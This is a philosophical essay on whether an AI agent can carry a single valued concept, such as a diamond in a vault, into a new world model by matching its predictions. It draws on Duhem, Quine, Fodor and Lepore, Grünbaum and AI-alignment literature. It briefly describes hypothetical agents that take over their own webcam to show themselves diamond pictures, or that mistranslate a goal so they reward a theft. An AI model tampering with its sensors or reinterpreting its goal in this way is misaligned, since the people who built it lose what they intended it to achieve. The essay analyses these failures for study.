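# Confirmation holism and the predictive content of a single valued concept

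## What it means to translate a valued concept by its predictions

Confirmation holism is the view that observation tests bodies of theory together rather than single statements. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave its best-known defence, and most discussion since has concerned science, such as which hypothesis a physicist should give up when an experiment has an unexpected result. The view also bears on goals. An agent that wants a diamond to stay in a vault has to describe that goal in terms of some model of the world. If it later adopts a better model, it needs a way to identify the diamond in the new model. It could work out what the diamond's presence predicts and look for whatever predicts the same in the new model. This search requires a single concept to have predictions of its own, which holists deny.

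### World models and latent variables

A world model is an agent's account of which states the world can be in, how they change and what observations they produce. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses a very simple kind. At each time step, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the agent's action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. The learned models now built for robots and video prediction are far larger, but Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, defines them in much the same way. Their internal state has to summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions.

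The agent cannot see the hidden state and has to infer it from observations. A latent variable is a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not observe directly but that helps explain what it observes. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that much of an ordinary person's world is latent in this sense. Trees, rocks and cars are latent because the eye receives only light, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video feed.

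People's values concern these latent things. For example, someone may hope that a person who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life, and may never learn whether this is true. A utility function, which assigns each possible state a number for how good it is, will therefore usually take latent variables as inputs. A valued concept is a concept in the world model that the utility function takes as an input, such as "diamond in the vault".

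### What happens when the model changes

De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can compute from its model how well it is doing. Someone then replaces the model with a quantum one, which may not refer to atoms at all. The old utility function U assigns a number to every state in a set O₀, but the new model has a different set of states, O₁, and U assigns no value to any of them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can no longer rank outcomes by its goal, which is different from learning that the goal is out of reach.

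In *Ontology identification*, Yudkowsky supposes that programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. In the machine's model, every carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and diamond is any type-6 object bonded to exactly four others. The machine then finds evidence for nuclear physics. The commonsense response is to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and knows of no formula for it.

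If a machine could consider only classical atomic universes, the simplest one that fit its data would contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

Even a sensible rebinding may have to settle a question the old goal left open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Nobody could have asked, in the terms of the original utility function, whether it counts as carbon when valuing diamonds.

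An agent can avoid this difficulty if its utility function refers only to its own observations, because those do not change with the model. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and its observations are only a proxy for that. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds, which will take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

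### Predictive states

Still, de Blanc treats the agent's actions and observations as fixed features of its embodiment, so two models with different ontologies can both make predictions in terms of the same actions and observations. Research on predictive state representations describes a system in these terms alone.

Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, set it out as follows. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A test t is a possible continuation a₁o₁…aₖoₖ, and p(t | h) is the probability that the agent will observe o₁…oₖ if, after h, it performs a₁…aₖ. Two histories h and h′ are in the same predictive state when

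p(t | h) = p(t | h′) for every test t, of every length.

A table of predictions would have a row for every history and a column for every test. Histories in the same predictive state have identical rows. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) similarly define equivalence for processes that nobody acts on, where two histories are equivalent if and only if they give the same distribution over futures. The table is infinite, but a finite number of "core tests" is often enough to fill it in, because every other column is a weighted sum of theirs. This research rests on the strong claim, stated in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), that someone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about the state.

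Two situations share a predictive state only if they lead to the same forecasts for every test, including tests the agent hasn't run. A real diamond and a good fake may lead to the same forecasts while the agent only watches a screen, but they belong to different predictive states if opening the vault and testing the stone with a file would tell them apart.

A concept like "diamond in the vault" corresponds to many predictive states, which can differ on nearly everything except the diamond. Suppose the model also tracks ten other yes-or-no matters, such as whether the lights are on and whether it is raining outside, and that any two combinations differ in their forecast for some test. The diamond is in the vault in 1,024 of these combinations, and each gives a different predictive state for an agent that knows which combination holds. An agent that is unsure about the rain is in yet another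 state, because its forecasts are an average over the combinations it considers possible, and the weights in that average can take any values.

The fit can also fail in the opposite direction, when one predictive state covers both a case where the valued thing is present and one where it is absent. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that a reward that depends on hidden states need not be a function of the predictive state and the action. Their main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the far end, and it can observe only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between. In the middle cell, the agent is carrying a load if it came from the loading end but not if it came from the unloading end. Its forecasts for all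 future observations are the same in both cases, but it is about to earn a reward at the unloading end only in the first. Five core tests are enough for all the ten-state model's predictions about observations, but those predictions contain nothing about the load. Kim makes the general point that a state can be sufficient for prediction and still lack distinctions that matter to reward.

### The concept-by-concept proposal

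If an old and a new model made the same forecasts, an agent could try to match states that give the same predictions and copy the utilities from old to new. But agents mostly replace a model because the new one predicts better, and then an old state may have no exact match in the new model. De Blanc therefore fits one approximate map between all the states of the two models at once. The proposal discussed here translates a single concept at a time.

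The predictive content of a valued concept C in the old model is how expected observations differ depending on whether C applies. We find it by comparing, for each test t, the probability of t given that C applies with the probability of t given that it does not. To translate C, we search the new model for a condition C′ that makes the same difference when it applies, then replace C with C′ in the utility function. We repeat this for each valued concept.

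The old atomic model implies that a diamond in the vault will sparkle under a lamp, weigh a certain amount and scratch glass. The quantum model has none of the old indivisible atoms, but it allows arrangements of fields that would sparkle, weigh the same and scratch glass. Under the proposal, the agent should now value those arrangements.

The method is appealing because the two models need to agree only on what the agent can do and observe. Because it translates concepts one at a time, an agent could give up most of its physics and keep its concept of a diamond. The method also appears to avoid the webcam problem, because the agent values the condition that predicts the observations rather than the observations themselves. A photograph in front of the lens matches the diamond on one test but fails others, such as weighing the vault's contents.

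Some recent writing also ties concepts to prediction. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post about whether human and artificial minds pick out the same things, takes a concept to "bind to reality" when an agent can get solid predictive power from it. Wentworth, who stresses that values concern latent variables, similarly says that examining one tree tells you about others, and that even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. Both treat predictive power as a sign that a concept picks out something real. The proposal depends on the stronger claim that a translation has to preserve only predictive content.

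That stronger claim rests on verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is what would count as evidence for its truth. If verificationism is right, a C′ with the same predictive content as C means the same as C, so the agent loses nothing by replacing C with C′. If it is wrong, the search may find something that has all the observable signs of a diamond but is not one.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, develops a closely related proposal and gives a reason for it that a verificationist would recognise. Two hypotheses can disagree about which actions earn a reward but agree about every observation the agent could make, so no agent could learn which is correct. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards only to states that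 differ in their observable consequences. Such a reward function stays defined when the model changes, as long as the actions and observations remain the same.

Kosoy also proves that for each such reward function that is continuous and respects probabilistic mixtures of states, there is an experiment whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. An agent can value something by this evidence and still rarely collect it. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, a machine makes paperclips inside a shuttered box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them. The machine does best to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

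The load in the corridor does not qualify, since no future experiment would reveal it. Kosoy also allows a wider class of reward functions that depend on the agent's history, but an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again. Kosoy leaves open how to turn a reward function written for one model into one that has a value in all of them, which is a more serious gap for an agent with an existing goal. The construction also assigns rewards to whole states and does not specify what any one concept contributes to a state's predictions, which the concept-by-concept proposal requires.

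### A vault with one camera

The diamond in the vault comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center about how to get a predictive model to reveal facts that do not appear on camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later article from the center, describes the basic scene. A vault contains a diamond and a set of cameras, and a machine-learning system is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the system predicts that the diamond will stay put or that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

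A stripped-down version, with one camera and three statements, is enough for the argument about holism:

- D: the diamond is in the vault.
- S: the camera shows a diamond.
- W: the camera's wiring is normal.

A camera with normal wiring shows a diamond when there is one and an empty vault when there is not. If the wiring is not normal, the camera shows the opposite. The camera therefore shows a diamond exactly when D (there is a diamond) and W (the wiring is normal) have the same truth value.

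| Diamond in the vault (D) | Wiring normal (W) | Camera shows a diamond (S) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

D and W are independent, so until someone looks at the screen, learning about the wiring gives no information about the diamond. The probability of W is w, which may be close to 1 in a well-kept vault and much lower after a careless repair.

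S is the observation and D is the valued concept. W is an auxiliary assumption, a claim the agent needs in order to draw a prediction. It belongs to the surrounding theory, which is everything else in the world model that links the valued concept to observation. A real vault would involve many more such assumptions, about the power supply, the lens and which camera the screen is connected to.

Suppose the agent is about to replace its world model and wants to carry D across by the method above. It begins by listing what D predicts, starting with the camera. The holist asks whether the diamond's being in the vault predicts anything about what the camera will show if the agent assumes nothing about W.

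## The holist argument: only bodies of theory make predictions

An agent that assumes nothing about the wiring cannot predict the camera's picture from the diamond alone. Holists think that almost every claim about the world likewise yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. They reached this view by looking at how physicists test hypotheses, and Quine later drew conclusions from it about meaning and translation.

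### Duhem on experiments in physics

The French physicist Pierre Duhem stated the view in an 1894 article. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, finds that it was new at the time. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem illustrates the view with an experiment on polarised light, whose vibrations all run in one direction. F. E. Neumann had proposed that this direction is parallel to the "plane of polarisation", which physicists could identify by experiment. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a suitably polarised beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. Wiener found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

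Duhem objects that Neumann's proposal did not predict the bands by itself. Wiener also assumed that light is a periodic vibration at right angles to the ray, that its intensity depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and that a photographic plate registers that intensity. The missing bands showed that at least one of these claims was false, but not which one. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposal by assuming that intensity depends on the average potential energy instead.

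Duhem thinks that a physicist with a failing theory is in the same position as a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body. The doctor cannot take the patient apart and examine each piece, as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch.

The standard example comes from astronomy. To predict where a planet will appear, astronomers need Newton's law of gravitation, a list of the other bodies that pull on the planet, and the optics of their telescopes. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, contrasts two cases in which such a prediction failed. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the auxiliary assumption that they knew of all the planets, which led them to Neptune. Mercury's closest point to the Sun also advanced in a way that Newton's law could not explain. This time physicists gave up the law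 in favor of Einstein's theory of relativity, which explained the advance. The two problems had the same logical structure, but solving the first did not show how to solve the second.

Duhem thought that when a prediction fails, logic leaves physicists free to choose which hypothesis to give up, but "good sense" guides them, so the choice is not arbitrary. Newton's followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Strictly, this refuted only the Newtonian system of optics as a whole, and a determined physicist could have kept the projectile hypothesis and changed the forces that act on the projectiles. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the hypothesis for years, gave it up anyway. Duhem credited this to good sense, which he thought does not persuade everyone at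 the same time or to the same degree.

Verhaegh separates two claims that are often grouped under Duhem's name. The prediction thesis is that only a cluster of hypotheses, not a single one, implies an observable regularity. The falsification thesis is that when a prediction fails, logic does not determine which hypothesis in the cluster is false. Much of the dispute about holism concerns falsification, but the objection to translating a valued concept by its predictions depends only on the prediction thesis, which even prominent critics of holism such as the philosopher Elliott Sober accept.

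Duhem applied these claims mainly to physics. He thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can describe the result without relying on any theory of nerves. But he added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on the physics behind it. Someone who checks on a diamond through a camera relies on physics in much the same way.

### From terms to sentences to whole theories

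Quine extended the view to all knowledge, including common sense, mathematics and logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacks two assumptions he found in earlier empiricists. One is that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, while others depend on facts. The other is reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement has its own connection to experience. *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought* (Severo, 2012) recounts that Quine did not yet know Duhem's work and added a footnote crediting him only when he reprinted the essay.

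Quine's history of reductionism is about how large a piece of language must be to have empirical meaning. John Locke and David Hume took single terms as the unit. They held that every idea had to come directly from the senses or be a compound of ideas that did. According to Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, Hume identified an apple with the impressions of it. Since those impressions are many and brief, Hume concluded that people are confused when they think they have seen the same apple twice.

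Jeremy Bentham found a way to take sentences as the unit instead. We can explain a term by translating every sentence in which it occurs, without having to find an object or a synonym for it. For example, we can explain "the average family has 1.8 children" by a sentence about dividing the number of children by the number of families, and no part of the new sentence stands for an average family. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made this method central to the philosophy of mathematics. It also let empiricists hope that whole sentences about apples would translate into whole sentences about impressions.

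Rudolf Carnap made the most serious attempt in his 1928 book, the *Aufbau*. He wanted to define the concepts of science in terms of sense experience, logic and set theory. The crucial step was to go from experiences of colour to colours at points in space and time, and Carnap gave rules for assigning colours to those points. One rule, as Severo explains, was that a spot nobody is looking at should change colour as slowly as the rest of the assignment allows. A wall that looks red at noon and again at five past therefore counts as red in between.

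Quine objects that these rules never translate a sentence such as "red is at this point now" into a sentence about experience. They are instructions for filling in the whole map of colours so that it is as smooth and simple as possible, and for revising it as more experiences arrive. Whether a flash of red belongs on the map depends on whether it was a hallucination, which depends on how it fits with other experiences. The words "is at" would therefore have remained undefined even if Carnap had worked out every detail.

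By 1936 Carnap had settled for something weaker than definition, which Quine calls reduction forms. A definition gives an equivalent for each sentence that contains a term, so in principle we could do without the term. A reduction form gives only some of the sentences that such a sentence implies and some that imply it. For example, if a lump is placed in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether a lump that never gets wet is soluble, so it explains "soluble" only in part and does not allow us to eliminate the term. In a passage of *The Logical Syntax of Language* that Severo quotes, Carnap also accepted Duhem's view that a test applies to the whole system of physics.

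Quine concluded that a sentence is still too small to be the unit of empirical significance. He wrote that our statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and that the unit is the whole of science, although he later preferred to speak of clusters of sentences. It follows that we can keep any statement, whatever we experience, if we change enough of the others. Someone who sees an empty vault on the screen can still maintain that the diamond is there by supposing that the wiring is faulty or, if necessary, that they are hallucinating.

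Some statements do seem to be tied to particular experiences. If we walked down Elm Street and saw no brick houses, we would give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, not revise our physics. Quine attributes this to our habit of changing our system of beliefs as little as possible. The apparent link between the statement and the experience is only how likely we are in practice to revise that statement rather than another.

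### The argument from Peirce and Duhem

*Epistemology Naturalized* turns these observations into an argument about translation. It combines Duhem's view of evidence with a view of meaning that Quine takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. We can set it out in six steps:

1. What a statement means is how the experiences we could have would differ depending on whether it is true.
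2. Apart from reports of observation, statements have evidence for or against them only as parts of larger blocks of theory.
3. A typical statement about physical things therefore has no experiential implications that belong to it alone. A large enough block of theory does have them.
4. A translation of a theory is correct if the theory as a whole has the same experiential implications after translation as before.
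5. Different translations of the individual statements can meet this condition, because a change in how we translate one statement can be offset by a change in how we translate another.
6. Nothing therefore determines which of these translations of an individual statement is correct.

Peirce held that a statement's meaning is nothing more than its implications for experience. Duhem held that single statements have no separate implications of this kind. Together, these premises imply that single statements have no separate meanings. Quine thought that the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers to which Carnap belonged, had accepted Peirce's premise without facing its consequences.

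Severo illustrates the third step with the claim that most living plants produce oxygen in sunlight. Checking this requires further claims about how to detect oxygen and recognise a living plant. Grigoriev's everyday example, in *Meaning as Hypothesis*, is the statement "summers here are rainy". Whether rain on seven days out of thirty supports it depends on what else we believe, such as how much rain falls during the rest of the year.

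One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting Peirce's premise, as Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore do, though they agree with most of what Duhem and Quine say about evidence. Quine considered rejecting the premise but kept it, arguing that children and field linguists can learn a language only from what people say in circumstances that others can observe. Defenders of the concept-by-concept proposal cannot reject the premise either, because the proposal applies it to concepts by assuming that concepts with the same predictive content have the same meaning.

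The fifth step is the least secure. Quine says only that we should expect such alternative translations to exist, and gives no proof. According to Severo, Quine regarded the indeterminacy of translation as a conjecture but thought holism about evidence was obviously true. Grigoriev says that Quine never worked out in detail how the conclusion follows from the views of Peirce and Duhem. This weakness matters less for an agent about to rewrite its utility function, because the agent is already in trouble if the one concept it values has two acceptable translations, even if the rest of its language translates without difficulty.

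### From statements to concepts, and the exception for observation

Quine's argument is about statements, whereas a utility function takes concepts as inputs. This difference matters little, because a concept C gets its predictive content from the statement "C applies". If that statement implies nothing about experience on its own, C has no predictive content of its own.

In a footnote, Quine mentions a version of verificationism that starts with terms. C. I. Lewis held that the meaning of a term is a criterion in the mind for deciding whether the term applies to a thing we meet or imagine. An agent with such a criterion for "diamond" would still need statements, because to apply the criterion to a diamond it sees only through a camera, it must also judge whether the camera is reliable. Quine himself defines sameness of meaning for terms by way of statements. Two terms mean the same if we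 can exchange them in any statement without changing what that statement means. On this definition, terms cannot have more definite meanings than the statements that contain them.

Quine exempts observation sentences, such as "It's raining", from holism. An observation sentence is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same sensory stimulation, whatever their past experience. Such a sentence has its own empirical content, and linguists can translate it by finding a foreign sentence that people accept in the same circumstances.

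Quine thinks that observation sentences are mostly about physical bodies rather than private sensations, since speakers agree about bodies. He also allows that which sentences count as observational can vary with the community. Physicists may all recognise an X-ray tube where other people see a glass object full of wires, and a group of jewellers might agree that the stone in front of them is a diamond. But "there is a diamond in the vault" is not an observation sentence for someone looking at a screen, because their verdict depends on what they believe about the camera.

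In the vault example, S is the statement closest to an observation sentence. An agent that valued only a picture of a diamond on its screen could carry that goal over to a new model without translating anything else. That goal leads Yudkowsky's machine to take control of its own webcam. The exemption therefore covers the goals that nobody wanted to give the agent, but not a goal about the diamond itself.

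### Where the weights come from

Quine writes about what theories imply, but a world model usually gives probabilities. Morrison notes in *Evidential Holism* that this change affects Duhem's prediction and falsification theses differently. The prediction thesis, that only whole theories make predictions, can still be true. But the falsification thesis no longer follows from it, because if a theory makes an observation only more or less likely, a surprising result does not strictly refute anything. Probabilities also let us see exactly where a prediction depends on the rest of the theory.

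Let s range over the states in the agent's world model, and let "future" stand for the result of some test. Then

P(future | C) = Σₛ P(future | s) P(s | C).

This follows from the laws of probability, because a state already includes whether C applies, so learning C changes nothing once s is given. The term P(future | s) is the model's prediction from a completely specified state. The term P(s | C) is the weight that state receives when the agent knows only that C applies. The weight is zero if C does not apply in s, and P(s) divided by P(C) if it does.

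C determines only which states have a weight above zero. The sizes of the weights depend on P(s), which reflects the agent's opinions about everything else in the model. If there are ten other yes-or-no questions, as in the earlier example, C applies in 1,024 states. The agent then needs 1,023 independent numbers to fix their weights, and none of these numbers is part of the concept of a diamond.

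Without the weights, we can say only that P(future | C) lies between the lowest and highest values of P(future | s) among the states where C applies. If those two values are close together, C predicts something almost by itself. The extreme case is an observation sentence, such as "the camera shows a diamond". The probability that the camera shows a diamond is 1 in every state where that sentence is true, so the weights make no difference.

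For D, the range is as wide as it can be. The diamond is there in two of the four states. In one of them the wiring is normal and the camera certainly shows a diamond, and in the other the wiring is not normal and the camera certainly does not. D and W are independent, so the weights are w and 1 − w, and

P(S | D) = 1 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = w.

By the same reasoning, P(S | not D) = 1 − w. The presence of the diamond therefore changes the probability of the picture by 2w − 1.

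| Probability of normal wiring (w) | P(S \| D) | P(S \| not D) | Difference the diamond makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

At w = 0.9, a diamond in the vault predicts a diamond on the screen. At 0.5 it predicts nothing about the screen, and at 0.1 it predicts that the screen will show an empty vault. Neumann's proposal about polarised light likewise predicted bands if a physicist measured intensity by kinetic energy, but no bands if the physicist measured it by potential energy.

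The agent in the middle row, with w = 0.5, still makes an assumption about the wiring, namely that a fault is exactly as likely as not. This agent learns nothing about the picture from D alone and, if the probability of D is also one half, nothing from the wiring alone. Yet D and W together determine the picture. An agent that listed the predictions of each concept separately would therefore list none, and would miss everything its theory predicts about the screen.

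### A compensating translation

An obvious response is to take the weights out of the content. The agent could record that a diamond predicts a picture of a diamond if the wiring is normal and a picture of an empty vault if it is not. This record stays the same whatever the value of w. But the record mentions the wiring, so the agent can use it in a new model only after finding the wiring there. The agent therefore has to translate two concepts, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

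Suppose D and W each have a probability of one half, and the agent translates D as "the diamond is not in the vault" and W as "the wiring is not normal". Before the translation, the camera showed a diamond exactly when D and W had the same truth value. Two statements have the same truth value exactly when their negations do, so the translation leaves this rule unchanged. It also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each of the four combinations of D and W has a probability of one quarter. Every prediction about S therefore stays the same, including those that depend on what the agent has learned about the diamond or the wiring.

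Changing the translation of D alone would not have worked. The old theory predicts a picture of a diamond when the diamond is there and the wiring is normal. With only D reversed, it would wrongly predict the same picture when the vault is empty and the wiring is normal. Reversing W as well corrects the prediction, which is the kind of compensation involved in the fifth step of Quine's argument.

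The utility function does not change to compensate. If it gave 1 to states where D is true and 0 to the others, it now gives 1 to states where the diamond is gone. The agent could watch a thief take the diamond and reverse the wiring, see the same picture as before, and count this as success.

Severo discusses a similar exchange in physics. If we swap the words "proton" and "electron" throughout a physical theory, its predictions stay the same. Severo treats this case as trivial because the two versions become logically equivalent once we translate both into ordinary technical English. Which word goes with which particle hardly matters to a physicist who cares only about having a correct theory, but it matters a great deal to an agent whose utility function mentions protons and not electrons. The vault also allows such an exchange. With both probabilities at one half, the agent could translate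 D as W and W as D, and from then on it would value good wiring.

The example uses even probabilities. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the wiring could reject the reversed translation because it matches a statement with a probability of 0.9 to one with a probability of 0.1. But Peirce's standard gives the agent no reason to insist on preserving its degrees of confidence, because confidence in the wiring is not an observation. If we reverse the probabilities of D and W along with the statements, every prediction about the screen is again the same.

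More instruments do not necessarily help. Suppose there is also a scale under the diamond, which gives the right reading if its mechanism is normal and the wrong one if it is not. The agent can then reverse its translations of the diamond, the wiring and the mechanism all at once, and every joint prediction about the screen and the scale will stay the same. It can compare the readings to find out whether the two instruments agree, but to find out whether both are right or both are wrong, it needs a further assumption, such as that instruments usually work, and that assumption belongs to the surrounding theory.

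The vault example shows that preserving predictions is not enough, in principle, to preserve what an agent values. Real theories are much less symmetrical than the vault, so they may not allow such reversals.

### Grünbaum's objection

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued that the claim usually credited to Duhem and Quine is either false or trivial. Suppose that a hypothesis H and some auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation, and the observation does not occur. A holist says that we can keep H by revising A. Grünbaum replies in *The duhemian argument* that this requires a revised set of assumptions that, together with H, implies what we observed. Such a set is easy to find in the vault example, because a diamond and faulty wiring together imply the empty picture. But logic does not guarantee that one exists in every case, so the holist has to produce it each time.

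A holist can always keep a hypothesis despite contrary evidence by letting its words change their meanings. Grünbaum's example, which Verhaegh retells, is the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans. People drink buttermilk and stay well, but we can keep the sentence if we let "ordinary buttermilk" mean what "arsenic" now means. Grünbaum thought this kind of holism was true but uninformative.

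Grünbaum tried to refute the holist claim with a counterexample from geometry. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that the counterexample fails. Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, holds that Duhem's own thesis differs from the one Grünbaum attacked.

Quine accepted the charge of triviality in a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, saying that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial" and that he had never put it forward as interesting in itself. He needed it only to argue that we cannot divide a theory's empirical content among its sentences, or separate understanding a term from other information about its object. In a later book he added that a holist does not have to explain the unexpected observation, only to weaken the theory until it no longer implies the false prediction. Severo points out that this is always possible.

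Neither reply weakens the case against translating a single concept. That case depends on D having no implications for the screen until we add a claim about the wiring, and Grünbaum's objection does not affect this.

Quine also said that he was not concerned to avoid cases like the buttermilk, because he doubted that there is a sharp line between changing a belief and changing a meaning. Duhem had described a case in which the line is hard to find. When a falling body does not accelerate uniformly, physicists keep the law of free fall and say that the body was not falling freely, because the air resisted it. Some of Duhem's contemporaries concluded that the law is really a definition of "free fall". Duhem replied that physicists could one day decide to give up the law, as they had given up the principle that light travels in straight lines, which had once served almost as the definition of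 a straight line.

A scientist gains nothing by changing what a sentence's words mean to save it from refutation, so Grünbaum could dismiss the manoeuvre. But if "buttermilk" were reinterpreted to mean arsenic, an agent whose utility function contains the word would start to pursue arsenic. If the agent identifies meaning with predictive content, it can reject the new reading only by finding a prediction that has changed, and there may be none if the readings of enough other words change as well.

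## The reply that reference, not evidence, fixes what is valued

Another reason an agent could reject the arsenic reading is that people learned the word "buttermilk" from buttermilk. No change elsewhere in the theory can alter this fact about how the word came into use. If facts like this determine what a concept refers to, a single concept could have its own content to carry into a new model, even if Duhem and Quine are right that evidence bears only on bodies of theory.

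### Holism about evidence and holism about meaning

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the terms in a language or theory depend on one another. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), a change in the meaning of any one term changes those of all the rest. Atomism is the opposite view, that each term has its meaning independently of the others. Bilgrami explains in *Reference and Naturalism* (1998) that an atomist thinks someone could have a single belief and no others. If atomism is true, an agent could keep its concept of a diamond while replacing everything else it believes.

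Confirmation holism alone does not imply meaning holism. Quine's argument for meaning holism also needs Peirce's premise, a form of verificationism. Morrison notes that the strength of the conclusion depends on how much theory a prediction requires. Meaning holism follows if a prediction requires the whole of science, but if it requires only a cluster of claims, the result is molecularism, on which a term's meaning depends on some but not all other terms.

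Fodor and Lepore reject verificationism, but in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) they try to show that the argument fails even for verificationists, because its two premises contradict each other.

### The charge that "statement" has two senses

Fodor and Lepore, as Ávila Cañamares (2002) presents their argument in *La cruzada de Fodor y Lepore contra el holismo de Quine*, begin by asking what a statement is. If it is only a string of words with no fixed meaning, then it is true but uninteresting that we can keep any statement whatever the evidence. Lavoisier's experiments discredited the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, but anyone can still say "burning is the release of phlogiston" if the words can mean that a certain cat has whiskers.

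If a statement is instead a claim with its meaning included, it could not have had a different meaning and still been the same claim. According to Peirce, a claim's meaning is what would confirm it, so it could not have had different evidence either. But according to Duhem, what confirms a claim depends on the rest of the theory, and we learn from experience which evidence bears on which claim. So the same claim could have had different evidence after all.

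Fodor and Lepore conclude that Quine's argument looks sound only because "statement" can refer to either a claim or a sentence. Evidence confirms claims, which already have their meanings, while theories of meaning are about sentences, which could have meant something else.

The vault example illustrates their point. While the wiring is normal, a picture of a diamond is evidence that the diamond is there. If a thief reverses the wiring and the owner finds out, the same picture becomes evidence that the diamond is gone. The owner would naturally say that D is still the same claim about the same stone and only the evidence for it has changed. But if the meaning of D were the evidence for it, reversing the wiring would have changed what D means.

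They also argue from the way meanings combine. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, but what we can infer from a phrase does not depend only on what we can infer from each part. People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, though this does not follow from its being a pet or from its being a fish. The predictive content of a combination likewise depends on more than the predictive contents of its parts. When D and W each have a probability of one half, neither alone predicts anything about the picture, but together they make it certain. "It is raining" and "today is Tuesday" also predict nothing about the picture individually, and together they still leave its probability at one half.

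The philosopher Ned Block answers the case of the fish by counting conditional inferences. From "it's a pet" we can infer "it weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish", and once we count such inferences, the parts determine the whole. Predictions conditional on the wiring would do the same for D, but they help a holist, not someone who wants D to have predictions of its own.

### Replies on Quine's behalf

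Samir Okasha defended Quine's inference against Fodor and Lepore in 2000, and Ávila Cañamares explains why its two premises are consistent. Verificationism ties meaning to evidence but does not specify whether words, sentences or theories have both. Fodor and Lepore assume that any sentence with a meaning has it essentially and by itself. Quine holds that a sentence has its meaning, like its evidence, only as part of a theory. Demanding that each sentence have by itself what the whole theory has is like inferring that every stone in the Taj Mahal is large because the building is.

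Ávila Cañamares also accuses Fodor and Lepore of breaking their promise to criticise holism without relying on a rival theory of meaning. To separate what evidence confirms from what words mean, they must distinguish a theory from the language that expresses it. Quine thinks that this depends on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and they agree that he undermined that distinction as a distinction about evidence. They could separate theory from language by assuming that meaning consists in causal links to the world, but that is the atomism they promised not to assume. Bilgrami likewise finds that they rely on Fodor's atomist theory at a crucial point.

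Harrell (1996), in *Confirmation holism and semantic holism*, instead repairs the argument with a shorter version that avoids the double use of "statement". For a world model, we can certainly do without the word, since the predictive content of D depends on how likely the wiring is to be normal, whether D is a sentence or a claim.

­These replies show that Quine's premises are consistent, but they do not help an agent that translates one concept at a time.

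These three claims cannot all be true: that meaning is evidence, that only bodies of theory have evidence, and that a single concept has a meaning of its own. Fodor and Lepore reject the claim that meaning is evidence, while Quine and his defenders reject the claim that a single concept has its own meaning. The concept-by-concept proposal depends on both of these claims, so its defenders would have to deny that only bodies of theory have evidence.

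### How causal history could carry a value

Anyone who gives up verificationism needs another account of what a concept is about. The best-known alternative starts from a thought experiment in Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that seems the same at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two apart, and a speaker on Earth could share every belief about "water" with a double on Twin Earth. Putnam holds that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. On each planet it applied to whatever was the same liquid as the local samples, and finding out what that was might take any amount of research.

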